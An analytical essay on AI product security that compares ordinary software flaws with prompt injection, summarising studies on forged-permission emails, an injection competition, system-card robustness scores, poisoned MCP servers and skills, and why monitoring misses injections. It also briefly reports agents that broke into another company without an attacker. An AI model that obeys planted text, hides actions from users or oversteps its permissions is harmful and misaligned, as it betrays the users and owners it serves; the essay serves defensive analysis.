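Most of these are probably conventional apps written by an AI tool, so they are weak evidence of how intruders get into AI products. But the same well-understood mistake recurs across thousands of new programs, and every release of an AI product can introduce such mistakes. If testers find ten ordinary flaws a month and developers fix eight, the backlog grows by 24 a year, and a team that waits for it to be empty before testing the model will never test it.

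A team that fixes ordinary flaws first can set conditions for starting model testing. A shop might require that no customer data is reachable without a login and that its AI assistant's account can access only what it needs. Once both conditions are met, model testing begins and the remaining ordinary bugs go into the usual queue.

It is also a mistake to skip testing for injection because it has no complete fix. If an attacker gets one try per target, a filter that reduces an injection's success rate from 5% to 1% prevents four out of five successful attacks, and only testing shows whether the filter does that. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it earns. Testing also shows what a successful injection leads to, which the owner has to know to limit the damage.

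There is a better argument against testing models with ready-made attacks. *AI Security is Greater than Model Testing, It's an AppSec Problem* (2025), from Mindgard, a company that sells AI testing, says jailbreaks and injections are often "a distraction without context". Mindgard expects most attacks taken from research papers and open-source tools to fail on a finished product, because model makers patch them and a system prompt written for a specific job can resist them. If that's right, an owner learns very little from a week of running them. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that testers write for the specific product, which Mindgard recommends.

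### Permissions protect against both

Mindgard quotes Simon Willison's point that the harm from an injection depends on the product. Without private data or tools, an attacker might make a translation app talk like a pirate, but would do no real harm. By contrast, the BlueHat abstract describes a simple jailbreak that could delete tables from a live database connected to Copilot. If Copilot's account could read but not delete, the same jailbreak would destroy nothing, even if it still worked on the model. An administrator can make that change in an afternoon and test it by trying to delete something.

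Ordinary flaws can also give an attacker a way to reach the model, so fixing them sometimes prevents manipulation. While Moltbook's database accepted edits from strangers, anyone could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents read. According to The Decoder, Lilli's prompts were in the same database as everything else. Somebody with write access could have quietly changed the advice the assistant gave to thousands of consultants, without writing an adversarial prompt.

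Fixing ordinary flaws does not prevent an attack on the model when the product needs the permission that the attacker wants to abuse. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers and send messages for its owner. A prompt injection that makes it forward a private email uses only access that the assistant ought to have. The owner can require confirmation before each message goes out, but the tester still needs to find out whether people read messages before confirming them.

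Some output can cause harm without any further access, such as wrong medical advice or the bad patch that the GitHub assistant in IBM's tests could propose.

Not all ordinary repairs tighten permissions. Updating FFmpeg does not contain a manipulated model, though the isolation that Microsoft's colleagues added would help. Tightening permissions on the accounts and tokens the model uses is what limits the harm. Van Tuyl would start there, by asking what identity the owner gave the system, what it can read and do, and what happens when someone abuses that access.

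To answer the last of those questions, testers have to imagine what an attacker would tell the model to do, as they do in an assumed-breach test. A team that takes "fix ordinary flaws first" as a reason to work through a scanner's list of outdated components may put off the test that this premise most strongly supports.

### First in order, or most of the budget

The four premises are good reasons to do the ordinary security work early. Mindgard compares testing an untouched model to testing a newly installed database with no access controls, because the testers will fill a report with faults everyone expected and the developers will learn little about which to fix. If developers tighten permissions after testing the model, somebody also has to assess the results again.

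Design is an exception to fixing ordinary flaws first. Whether an agent should both read strangers' text and have powerful tools depends on the risk of manipulation, and changing that decision late may mean rebuilding the product. Spending a few hours on it before anyone writes much code can save more work than a long test afterwards.

The premises give much weaker support to spending most of the budget on ordinary flaws. Wiz found DeepSeek's database in minutes, and Carroll and Curry found the McHire flaws in hours. If the worst ordinary flaws are that easy to find, an owner can find them with little testing. Past breaches are also a poor guide to the budget, because they show where companies failed to look, not how much one more day of each kind of testing would reduce expected loss.

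Suppose a team has ten days for security testing. The first day of testing for ordinary flaws cuts expected loss by $40,000, and each further day is worth half as much as the one before. The first day of testing attacks on the model cuts expected loss by $12,000, and each further day is worth three quarters as much as the one before. If the team always picks the more valuable day next, it spends its first two days on ordinary flaws. Over the ten days, it spends four on ordinary flaws and six on the model.

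If each further day of ordinary testing is worth 80% of the previous one, the team still starts with ordinary flaws but spends eight of its ten days on them, almost reversing the split in the first case. This second case fits a product whose developers change the code every week, or one that nobody has tested before. A company that buys a yearly penetration test and has barely tested its new agent is probably closer to the first.

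## The argument that manipulation of the model will dominate as agents act on their own

People who expect manipulation of the model to become the main threat argue that past breaches are a poor guide to products that keep gaining new abilities. An assistant that drafts replies this year may send them next year and pay invoices the year after. They also argue that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and that each year agents read more text from strangers and hold more permissions. They say attackers are taking up the method, and they expect no defence as dependable as the repairs for ordinary flaws to arrive in time.

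"Dominate" could mean that manipulation of the model will account for most attempted attacks, most breaches, or most losses. The claim about attempts is the easiest to satisfy, because hiding a line of text in a web page takes almost no effort and the line can reach every agent that reads the page. For manipulation to cause most breaches, a fair number of those attempts must also work. For it to cause most losses, the manipulated agents must have access to something valuable. The claim about losses matters most to somebody dividing a testing budget.

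### Lies as well as instructions

The usual explanation of prompt injection is that a model receives commands and data in one stream of text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating the two would not be enough. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim, not an instruction, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An assistant that ignores everything outsiders write will also ignore genuine approvals.

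Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She holds that the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. Each norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it may be shared, such as consent. They consider the same five details of an agent's actions. An attacker can falsify the sender by forging a system message, or the terms by inventing a company policy.

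Their impossibility argument then has these steps:

1. An agent has to decide whether to take an action, such as paying a refund. It has verified some facts, but there are also claims that it cannot check.
2. In one possible situation the claims are true and the agent ought to act. In another, an attacker has made them up and the agent ought not to act.
3. The attacker has contradicted nothing that the agent verified, so the agent observes exactly the same thing in both situations.
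4. Whatever policy the agent follows, it therefore acts with the same probability, *p*, in both.
5. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*.
6. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

An agent that acts on 30% of such claims, for example, falls for 30% of the attacks and refuses 70% of the genuine requests. Training can change *p*, the share of claims the agent acts on, but the two error rates will still add up to 100%.

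The proof is short and hard to fault, so the argument depends on how often the proof's conditions hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not shown that such a pair of situations exists in every product. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. The proof also assumes that somebody has settled which actions are appropriate. If the agent can use a trusted check to find out whether the claim is true, the two situations no longer look alike and the theorem does not apply. For example, the agent could verify cryptographic proof of who sent a message, ask the user, or compare the claim with company records.

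Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to persist anyway, because each check covers only some claims and an attacker can invent any number of them. An attacker can also leave the facts alone and try to influence the agent's judgement. For instance, the attacker could write that an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account, and if that is true, a quick reply serves the user.

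The same theorem applies to people. A clerk who cannot reach the head of department must also risk either paying a fraudster or turning away a colleague. Companies have long handled this by making clerks look up approvals and by limiting how much they can pay on their own authority. The theorem fixes the sum of the two error rates, but not the harm each error does. If a wrong refund loses the shop $50 and a delayed one takes two minutes of an employee's time, the shop should hold every refund that depends on an unverified claim. So the argument shows only that an agent which must act on claims it cannot check will sometimes act on a lie. Experiments would have to measure how often that happens, and the product's owner would have to judge how much harm it does.

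### Forged permission in an email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran experiments on an email assistant that could send messages. The user had asked only for something harmless, such as a summary of the inbox. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails designed to make the assistant reply on the user's behalf, and a judge model gave it feedback after each failure. The attacker had three runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with under 1% for emails that had not been revised using this feedback.

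The most common trick was to include an earlier message, supposedly from the user, saying that his assistant could handle such replies. The assistant mistook this for an instruction from the user. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

The set-up favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the assistant's instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send messages without asking the user first, which removed the simplest check. A program could have caught many of the forgeries by searching the user's sent mail for the quoted message. The experiment is good evidence that current models accept forged permission, but weaker evidence that the attack would work on products that verify permission.

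Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta publishes to detect injections, did about as well as guessing at telling emails with a false claim of authority from harmless ones. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The filters were given only the email and not what the user had authorised, so the result is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

Training against injection made one model more likely to reply, without the user's authorisation, to emails that claimed authority. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 54.0% of cases, and SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injection, did so in 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign had learned to resist the typical wording of an injection, which these emails avoided.

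### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition to find out how often injections work when skilled people write them, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several model makers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

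The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. In each, the contestant controlled one thing the agent read, such as the text of an email, a comment in a file or an advertisement on a page. The contestant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, for instance marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a model graded the reply.

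Excluding duplicates, the contestants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The rates were much lower for three of Anthropic's models, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 13 models. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

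The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a stranger sending an email would have to guess both. The model makers also switched off any extra filters at the organisers' request. The organisers regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But real attackers can spread an attack over several turns, which the contest did not allow, and the rates include practice attempts that contestants never submitted for judging.

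For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers kept finding weaknesses in even the strongest throughout the contest. One attack template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The organisers then ran a selection of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A tester who runs published attacks against a strong model may therefore learn only that it resists attacks that work on weaker ones, which supports Mindgard's complaint about ready-made tests.

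More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak correlation that could easily be chance. The maker and its training methods seemed to matter more. So a company cannot count on a more capable model to resist attacks better unless its maker has worked on the problem.

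### What the 2026 system cards report

Some developers have worked on this problem. Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards, and several now report results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful attacks in its competitions. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic's results appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and OpenAI's appear in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

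| Model | Anthropic's results | OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. Within each column, the newest model does far better than its predecessor. OpenAI's card also covers a problem separate from manipulation, agents that overstep with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

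In Anthropic's results, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate is 20%. Successes probably cluster because some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost never succeed. If so, a tester with time for 15 more attempts will usually learn more by trying other parts of the product than by repeating the same attack.

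Anthropic reports an even better result for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, succeeded on 31.5% of attempts before Anthropic added safeguards. The Decoder says the Opus 5 result applies to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may be partly responsible for it. Opus 5 could also still be vulnerable in one scenario out of fifty, because a test of 129 scenarios can miss a weakness that rare.

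Robustness has not improved steadily. OpenAI's published robustness score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tests. Google's card for Gemini 3 gives no figure.

Results also depend on who writes the attacks. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The order is reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Luna is by far the weakest.

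Astra cut GPT-Red's success rate to 0.21%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so this figure partly measures how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark may also overstate the resistance of newer models, because Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models. A fixed set of old attacks also cannot include those a criminal would devise after seeing the new model. TechRepublic adds that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach at a company.

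### More agents, reading more

Better resistance reduces the number of successful attacks only if the number of attempts does not grow enough to offset the improvement. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. If attackers planted 1,000 emails a year for a company's agents to read, the newer model would cut successful attacks from five to two at those rates. If they planted 2,500 the next year, successful attacks would return to five.

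The number of agents is growing. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents and 23% were extending their use. In September 2026 OpenAI added a section on "dots" to its Astra card. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI intends to handle almost anything.

It is harder to show that each agent holds more permissions than it used to. Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in its 2026 list, but the ranking is a judgement about risk, not a measurement of access. An owner can find out for one product by comparing what its agent can read and do today with what it could a year ago.

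Reading more can also make an agent safer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited job to do for a user, then sent them a request that went beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier exchanges, but only 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, to about 24% each. A history of normal requests apparently helps a model recognise an abnormal one. But an attacker who can influence the early exchanges may teach the agent a false idea of what is normal.

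### Whether attackers are adopting the method

The largest recent count comes from OX Security, which sells software security. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included JavaScript and Python packages, which developers have long had to check for malicious code, and two newer kinds of component made for agents, MCP servers and agent skills. An MCP server offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job.

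OX examined the components it had flagged as suspicious. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the agent in a tool's description, and 16% ran code as soon as somebody installed or loaded them, a traditional attack by malicious packages. Among the flagged agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

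These are shares of the flagged components, not of all 542,207. OX counted suspicious components rather than victims, and a poisoned skill harms no one unless someone installs it. OX also benefits if customers believe they face a new threat. The zero for skills is easy to explain, because a skill is mostly text and usually has little code to run at installation. Even so, the study is evidence that people are publishing components that carry instructions aimed at agents. OX still regards malicious code as a major threat.

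OX also found that about two thirds of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where a customer cannot inspect the code. It judged 82% malicious from the first version it saw, leaving no clean version for comparison. A tester who only checks components for known flaws or unexpected changes could miss these.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This suggests that they intend to use or sell the tools, but it isn't evidence that their attacks have succeeded. At least one attacker has very probably succeeded, though, since the theft of Cline's publishing token seems to have begun with a prompt injection in an issue title.

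Attackers have adopted some methods of manipulating models more than others. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent saves and acts on in later sessions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat an agent's long-term memory as a future target, and most evidence of such elaborate attacks still comes from researchers. Most of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected were also demonstrations. Similarly, Siva Kumar searched online forums and found hand-written jailbreaks but no computer-generated ones. Attackers use methods that are easy and work, which for now probably means putting a few lines in an email, web page or skill.

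This evidence supports the claim about attempts better than the claims about breaches and losses. OX's components and the criminals' tools are preparations for attacks, and neither shows how many agents have obeyed a planted instruction or what they gave away.

### Whether defences will arrive in time

In December 2025, after its own testers found a new class of attacks on its browser agent Atlas, OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, but he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A commenter on his post objected that the weakness may be limited to current models, which take in all text as one stream, and that other designs seem possible.

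Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect developers to largely mitigate today's prompt injections without eliminating them, as happened with the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites the adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess may be able to make the computer run their own code. Programmers never found a single cure. Instead, they added checks, moved to languages that manage memory automatically, and set up processors to refuse to run code from areas meant for data.

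The comparison is fair in that a set of partial defences can make an attack much rarer. But the last of those defences works because a computer can record which areas of memory hold data, and a language model has no equivalent for the text it reads. Microsoft did not add that protection to Windows until 2004, 16 years after the Morris worm spread through a buffer overflow in 1988. If injection takes half as long to bring under control, companies will have deployed several generations of agents by then.

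Some defences separate trusted from untrusted data in the software around the model, so they don't rely on the model to tell them apart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses information-flow control to prevent indirect injection "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. Such a system labels each piece of data by its source and tracks the labels as the agent works, so it can block any sensitive action that untrusted data has influenced. Rewording a malicious email doesn't help an attacker, because the rule depends on the label.

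So strong defences already exist, but they limit what an agent can do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent which cuts off all influence from outside text will also ignore the genuine approval of a refund. Such a rule barely limits an assistant that summarises web pages, because it never needs to act on what a page tells it to do. It is much more limiting for a product that exists to handle requests from strangers. The pessimists' case is therefore strongest for agents that must act on outsiders' words without anyone checking them, and weak for products that can either avoid acting on those words or have someone check them.

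Some failures are much easier to fix. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with one he had not, which was to write to somebody outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed his approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The experiment had no attacker, so the instruction might be less effective against somebody who forges the approval.

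### What a fooled agent can take

Even a model that can always be fooled can do damage only within its permissions. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at OX, points out that "the agent already has the permissions it needs," so attackers have only to persuade it to use them. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how much the owner has allowed the agent to do.

An invented example shows how much the three claims about dominance can differ. Suppose that in one year attackers send 10,000 injections to the assistants of a group of online shops, and 0.2% of them work. They also make 500 attempts to exploit ordinary flaws in the shops' software, and 2% of those work. The injections account for 95% of the attempts and 20 of the 30 breaches, so attacks on the model dominate by both measures.

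Now suppose that each fooled assistant can open only one customer's account, which costs the shop $500, while each ordinary breach exposes a whole database and costs $1 million. The 20 injections cost $10,000 and the 10 ordinary breaches cost $10 million, so attacks on the model cause about a tenth of one percent of the loss. If one of the 20 assistants can search every account, that share rises to about 9%. If all of them can, it rises to two thirds, even though the models and the attackers are the same.

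## Whether attacks on the model are rare or go unseen

Comparing losses from the two kinds of attack requires knowing how many of each succeed. Public records contain few successful prompt injections. Some people take this to mean that such attacks are rare, while others think that victims fail to notice or report them. OWASP faced this disagreement when it compiled the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August.

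### How OWASP made its 2026 list

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by asking practitioners to vote. For 2026 it also gathered 7,714 records of flaws and incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years it had enough data to influence the ranking. Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as the other project lead, lists four sources in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV are public catalogues of software flaws, and AIAAIC collects reports of harm involving AI. OWASP used software to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify.

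The project leads gave the vote 75% of the weight and the records 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), they did so because they believed a single year of imperfect records should not overrule experienced practitioners. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the resulting order with the previous one.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
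| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text, images or sound that make a model follow an attacker |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaching people who should not see it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Bad components, models or data from suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns from |
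| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up huge computing bills |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of the system prompt and other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the store that retrieves documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing a model's output unchecked to other software |

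Voters put prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records, so it would have missed the list on the data alone. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the records, and it moved up two places. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the records agreed about sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition, but Lambros estimates that only about 29 practitioners voted in the survey. On a simple reading of the weights, one voter counted for about as much as 690 records.

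Lambros also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the rankings from the vote and the records, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been moderate or no better than chance.

The weights alone may not explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where a lower score is better. A risk ranked second in both lists would have scored 2 and beaten it, and sensitive information disclosure may well have been such a risk. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more than one place. Citadelo says that expert opinion kept injection at the top.

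OWASP calls its 6,639 records incidents, but a catalogue of software flaws also includes flaws that nobody has exploited. Many of the records are therefore probably reports of flaws rather than attacks, and the twelfth place reflects what people reported more than what attackers did.

### Whether strong defences explain the low count

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and concludes that the public count understates the risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, also takes the low count as a sign that defences are working.

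This could be true of incidents, but it doesn't fit a catalogue of flaws well. When people work hard on a kind of flaw, they usually find more examples of it. NVISO noted that valid prompt-injection reports from outside researchers rose sharply in 2025. If those reports rarely appear in public databases, this is more likely because companies keep them private or have nowhere suitable to file them.

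The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models' resistance cannot be the main reason for a low count. Narrow permissions could still be stopping the attacks from doing harm, in which case the injections work but the owner has no damage to report.

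OWASP goes on to credit "mature teams", which leaves out companies that connected an assistant to their email last month and have no filter. Successful attacks on those companies should still appear in the records if somebody notices them, so good defences can't explain why those attacks are missing.

Citadelo draws a different conclusion from the same count, writing that exploitation of prompt injection in production is "increasingly rare", mostly because teams focus on prevention. But OWASP first used incident data in 2026, and one count cannot show a trend.

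Lambros offers an explanation that doesn't depend on defences. People file a CVE entry when a specific version of a product has a flaw. In a prompt injection, the model works as designed but acts on text it should not have trusted. Often there is no version to name or patch to issue, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. He concludes that the mismatch between the vote and the records partly results from how the categories were drawn. His explanation has the best support, because one well-documented case shows it happening. OSV's entry on the Cline theft gives a compromised token as the cause and doesn't mention prompt injection, so a program that sorted the entry by its text would have no basis for counting the theft as one.

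### Four causes of a low count

A low count of model-level attacks can have four causes. Defences may block the attacks, victims may not notice them, people may notice them but leave them unreported or misfile them, or attackers may not be trying. The invented figures below show how each cause could lead to ten recorded incidents in a year.

| Cause | Attempts | Successes | Noticed | Recorded as model-level |
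|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unnoticed | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Unreported or misfiled | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only unnoticed attacks and unreported or misfiled ones involve hidden harm, with 190 incidents in each case. An owner who notices an attack can fix the weakness even without telling anyone, but if nobody notices, the attacker can come back.

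Blocked attacks do no harm, but they show that the owner needs to keep the defence working. If attackers aren't trying, the owner can safely spend less on the problem this year, but that could change as soon as somebody finds a profitable use for the method. All four causes probably contribute to the real count, in proportions nobody knows.

### How injections end up under other headings

Even a reported prompt injection can be recorded under another category. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a separate OWASP report on agents, which connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications. If an agent follows a planted instruction and misuses a tool, the incident could therefore be recorded as tool misuse. The six categories are not evidence that prompt injection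 drives most failures, as the headline claims, because they don't show how many incidents each category contains.

OWASP also divides the subject between two lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers models that are one component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that can use tools and remember things between sessions. Injections do the most damage in products with tools, so a reader who consults only the LLM list may miss the most important cases.

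The standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which Akhond and colleagues had to supplement for OpenClaw, has a similar effect. When an agent runs an attacker's code, a tester can correctly label the problem a code-generation flaw, but the label does not record that the attacker exploited it by writing to the model.

Public catalogues also cover some products more than others. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, and the five projects with the most security advisories are all coding agents or frameworks for building agents. The workflow tool n8n has 57 advisories and Claude Code has 22. Such tools have version numbers and many users who need to know about a flaw. The shop's own support assistant has neither, so if somebody manipulates it, the shop will probably fix the problem quietly.

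Mandatory reporting could bring some of these cases into the open, but *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes Europe's newest reporting duty as aimed at other problems. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their digital products that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement works well for a flaw in an outdated video component, but less well for an assistant misled by an email.

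### Signs that companies miss these attacks

Most monitoring looks for bad behavior, and Lambros lists the usual signs as errors, repeated attempts, abnormal exits and malformed output. A model following a planted instruction produces none of these. It "acts certain," he writes, and monitoring software treats a fluent, confident answer as a sign of health. If an injected email gets the shop's assistant to pay a refund, the payment log will show an order number, an amount and a time, as it would for a genuine one.

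In tests at IBM, Eykholt and colleagues found that monitoring systems treated the agent's actions as trusted because they came from an internal service, and that logs sometimes left out the agent's own steps. Conventional logs did record what the agent did to the systems around it, so an investigator could see that a command had run, but not which sentence in which document had led the model to run it.

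Attackers can also hide an injection from the user, as contestants had to do in most scenarios of Gray Swan's competition. These tests show that monitoring and users can miss an injection, but not how often this happens at companies under real attack.

Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports a survey of 450 security professionals. Cobalt, a testing company, commissioned the survey from a research firm. One in five respondents said their organisation had suffered an LLM security incident in the past year, 18% were unsure, and 19% preferred not to answer.

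That leaves 43% who presumably said no. If everyone who answered yes or no was right, the true share who had an incident is between 20% and 57%. If those who were unsure or silent had incidents at the same rate as the others, it is about 32%. Some of those who said no may have missed an incident, which would raise all three estimates.

The survey shows uncertainty about incidents more clearly than it shows how common prompt injection is. Nearly as many people couldn't say whether they had suffered an incident as said that they had. Cobalt's announcement doesn't define an LLM security incident, so respondents could have included an exposed database or an employee who pasted a password into a chatbot. Some may have been unsure only because incidents are another team's job. Answers also depended heavily on the respondent's role, with 57% of executives thinking that their organisation consistently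 met its deadlines for repairs, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work.

### Searches for attacks in the wild

Researchers can also look for attacks themselves instead of waiting for victims to report them. OX Security searched open-source components and found planted instructions. This finding weakens the theory that the count is low because nobody is trying, but it does not show that any agent followed the instructions.

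A crawl of the web for hidden instructions has the same limit, since it can count the pages that contain them but can't show whether an agent read those pages. Somebody also has to sort the results by purpose, because a hidden line may be a joke, a researcher's demonstration or a website owner's attempt to keep AI programs away.

A single search can also miss an attack that is added later. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that researchers identified as the first malicious MCP server in the wild. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added a single line that sent users' data out. That line was ordinary malicious code, but someone could add instructions for the model to a tool's description in the same way.

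Old records can reveal successful attacks. Bargury searched a public GitHub archive and recovered the deleted issue that very probably began the Cline theft, but only after somebody had used the stolen token. If the thief had never used it, the issue might still be unknown. This is one case, and Bargury already knew that something had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how many others a wider search would find.

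GitHub issues are unusual in being public and archived, whereas only the company can search its customers' emails. It could run stored emails through a newer filter, or rerun the agent's past decisions with the outsider's text removed and have a person examine each decision that changes. Both methods require a log of everything the model read, and IBM's testers sometimes found such logs missing.

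Decoys avoid this problem. A company can set up a fake assistant with worthless data and record every attempt to manipulate it, since real customers have no reason to write to it. To detect successful attacks, it can also put a fake password in the files that a real assistant reads and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries to use it. Neither method works against an attacker who studies the target and recognises the decoy, or one who wants a refund rather than a password.

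### How detection changes the ranking

Suppose a database contains 1,000 incidents at AI products, of which 900 involved ordinary flaws and 100 were attacks on the model. Ordinary incidents look nine times as common. Now suppose an ordinary incident has a 60% chance of being detected and an attack on the model has a 5% chance. Dividing each recorded count by its detection probability gives an expected true count of 900 ÷ 0.60 = 1,500 ordinary incidents and 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 attacks on the model, which makes the attacks more common.

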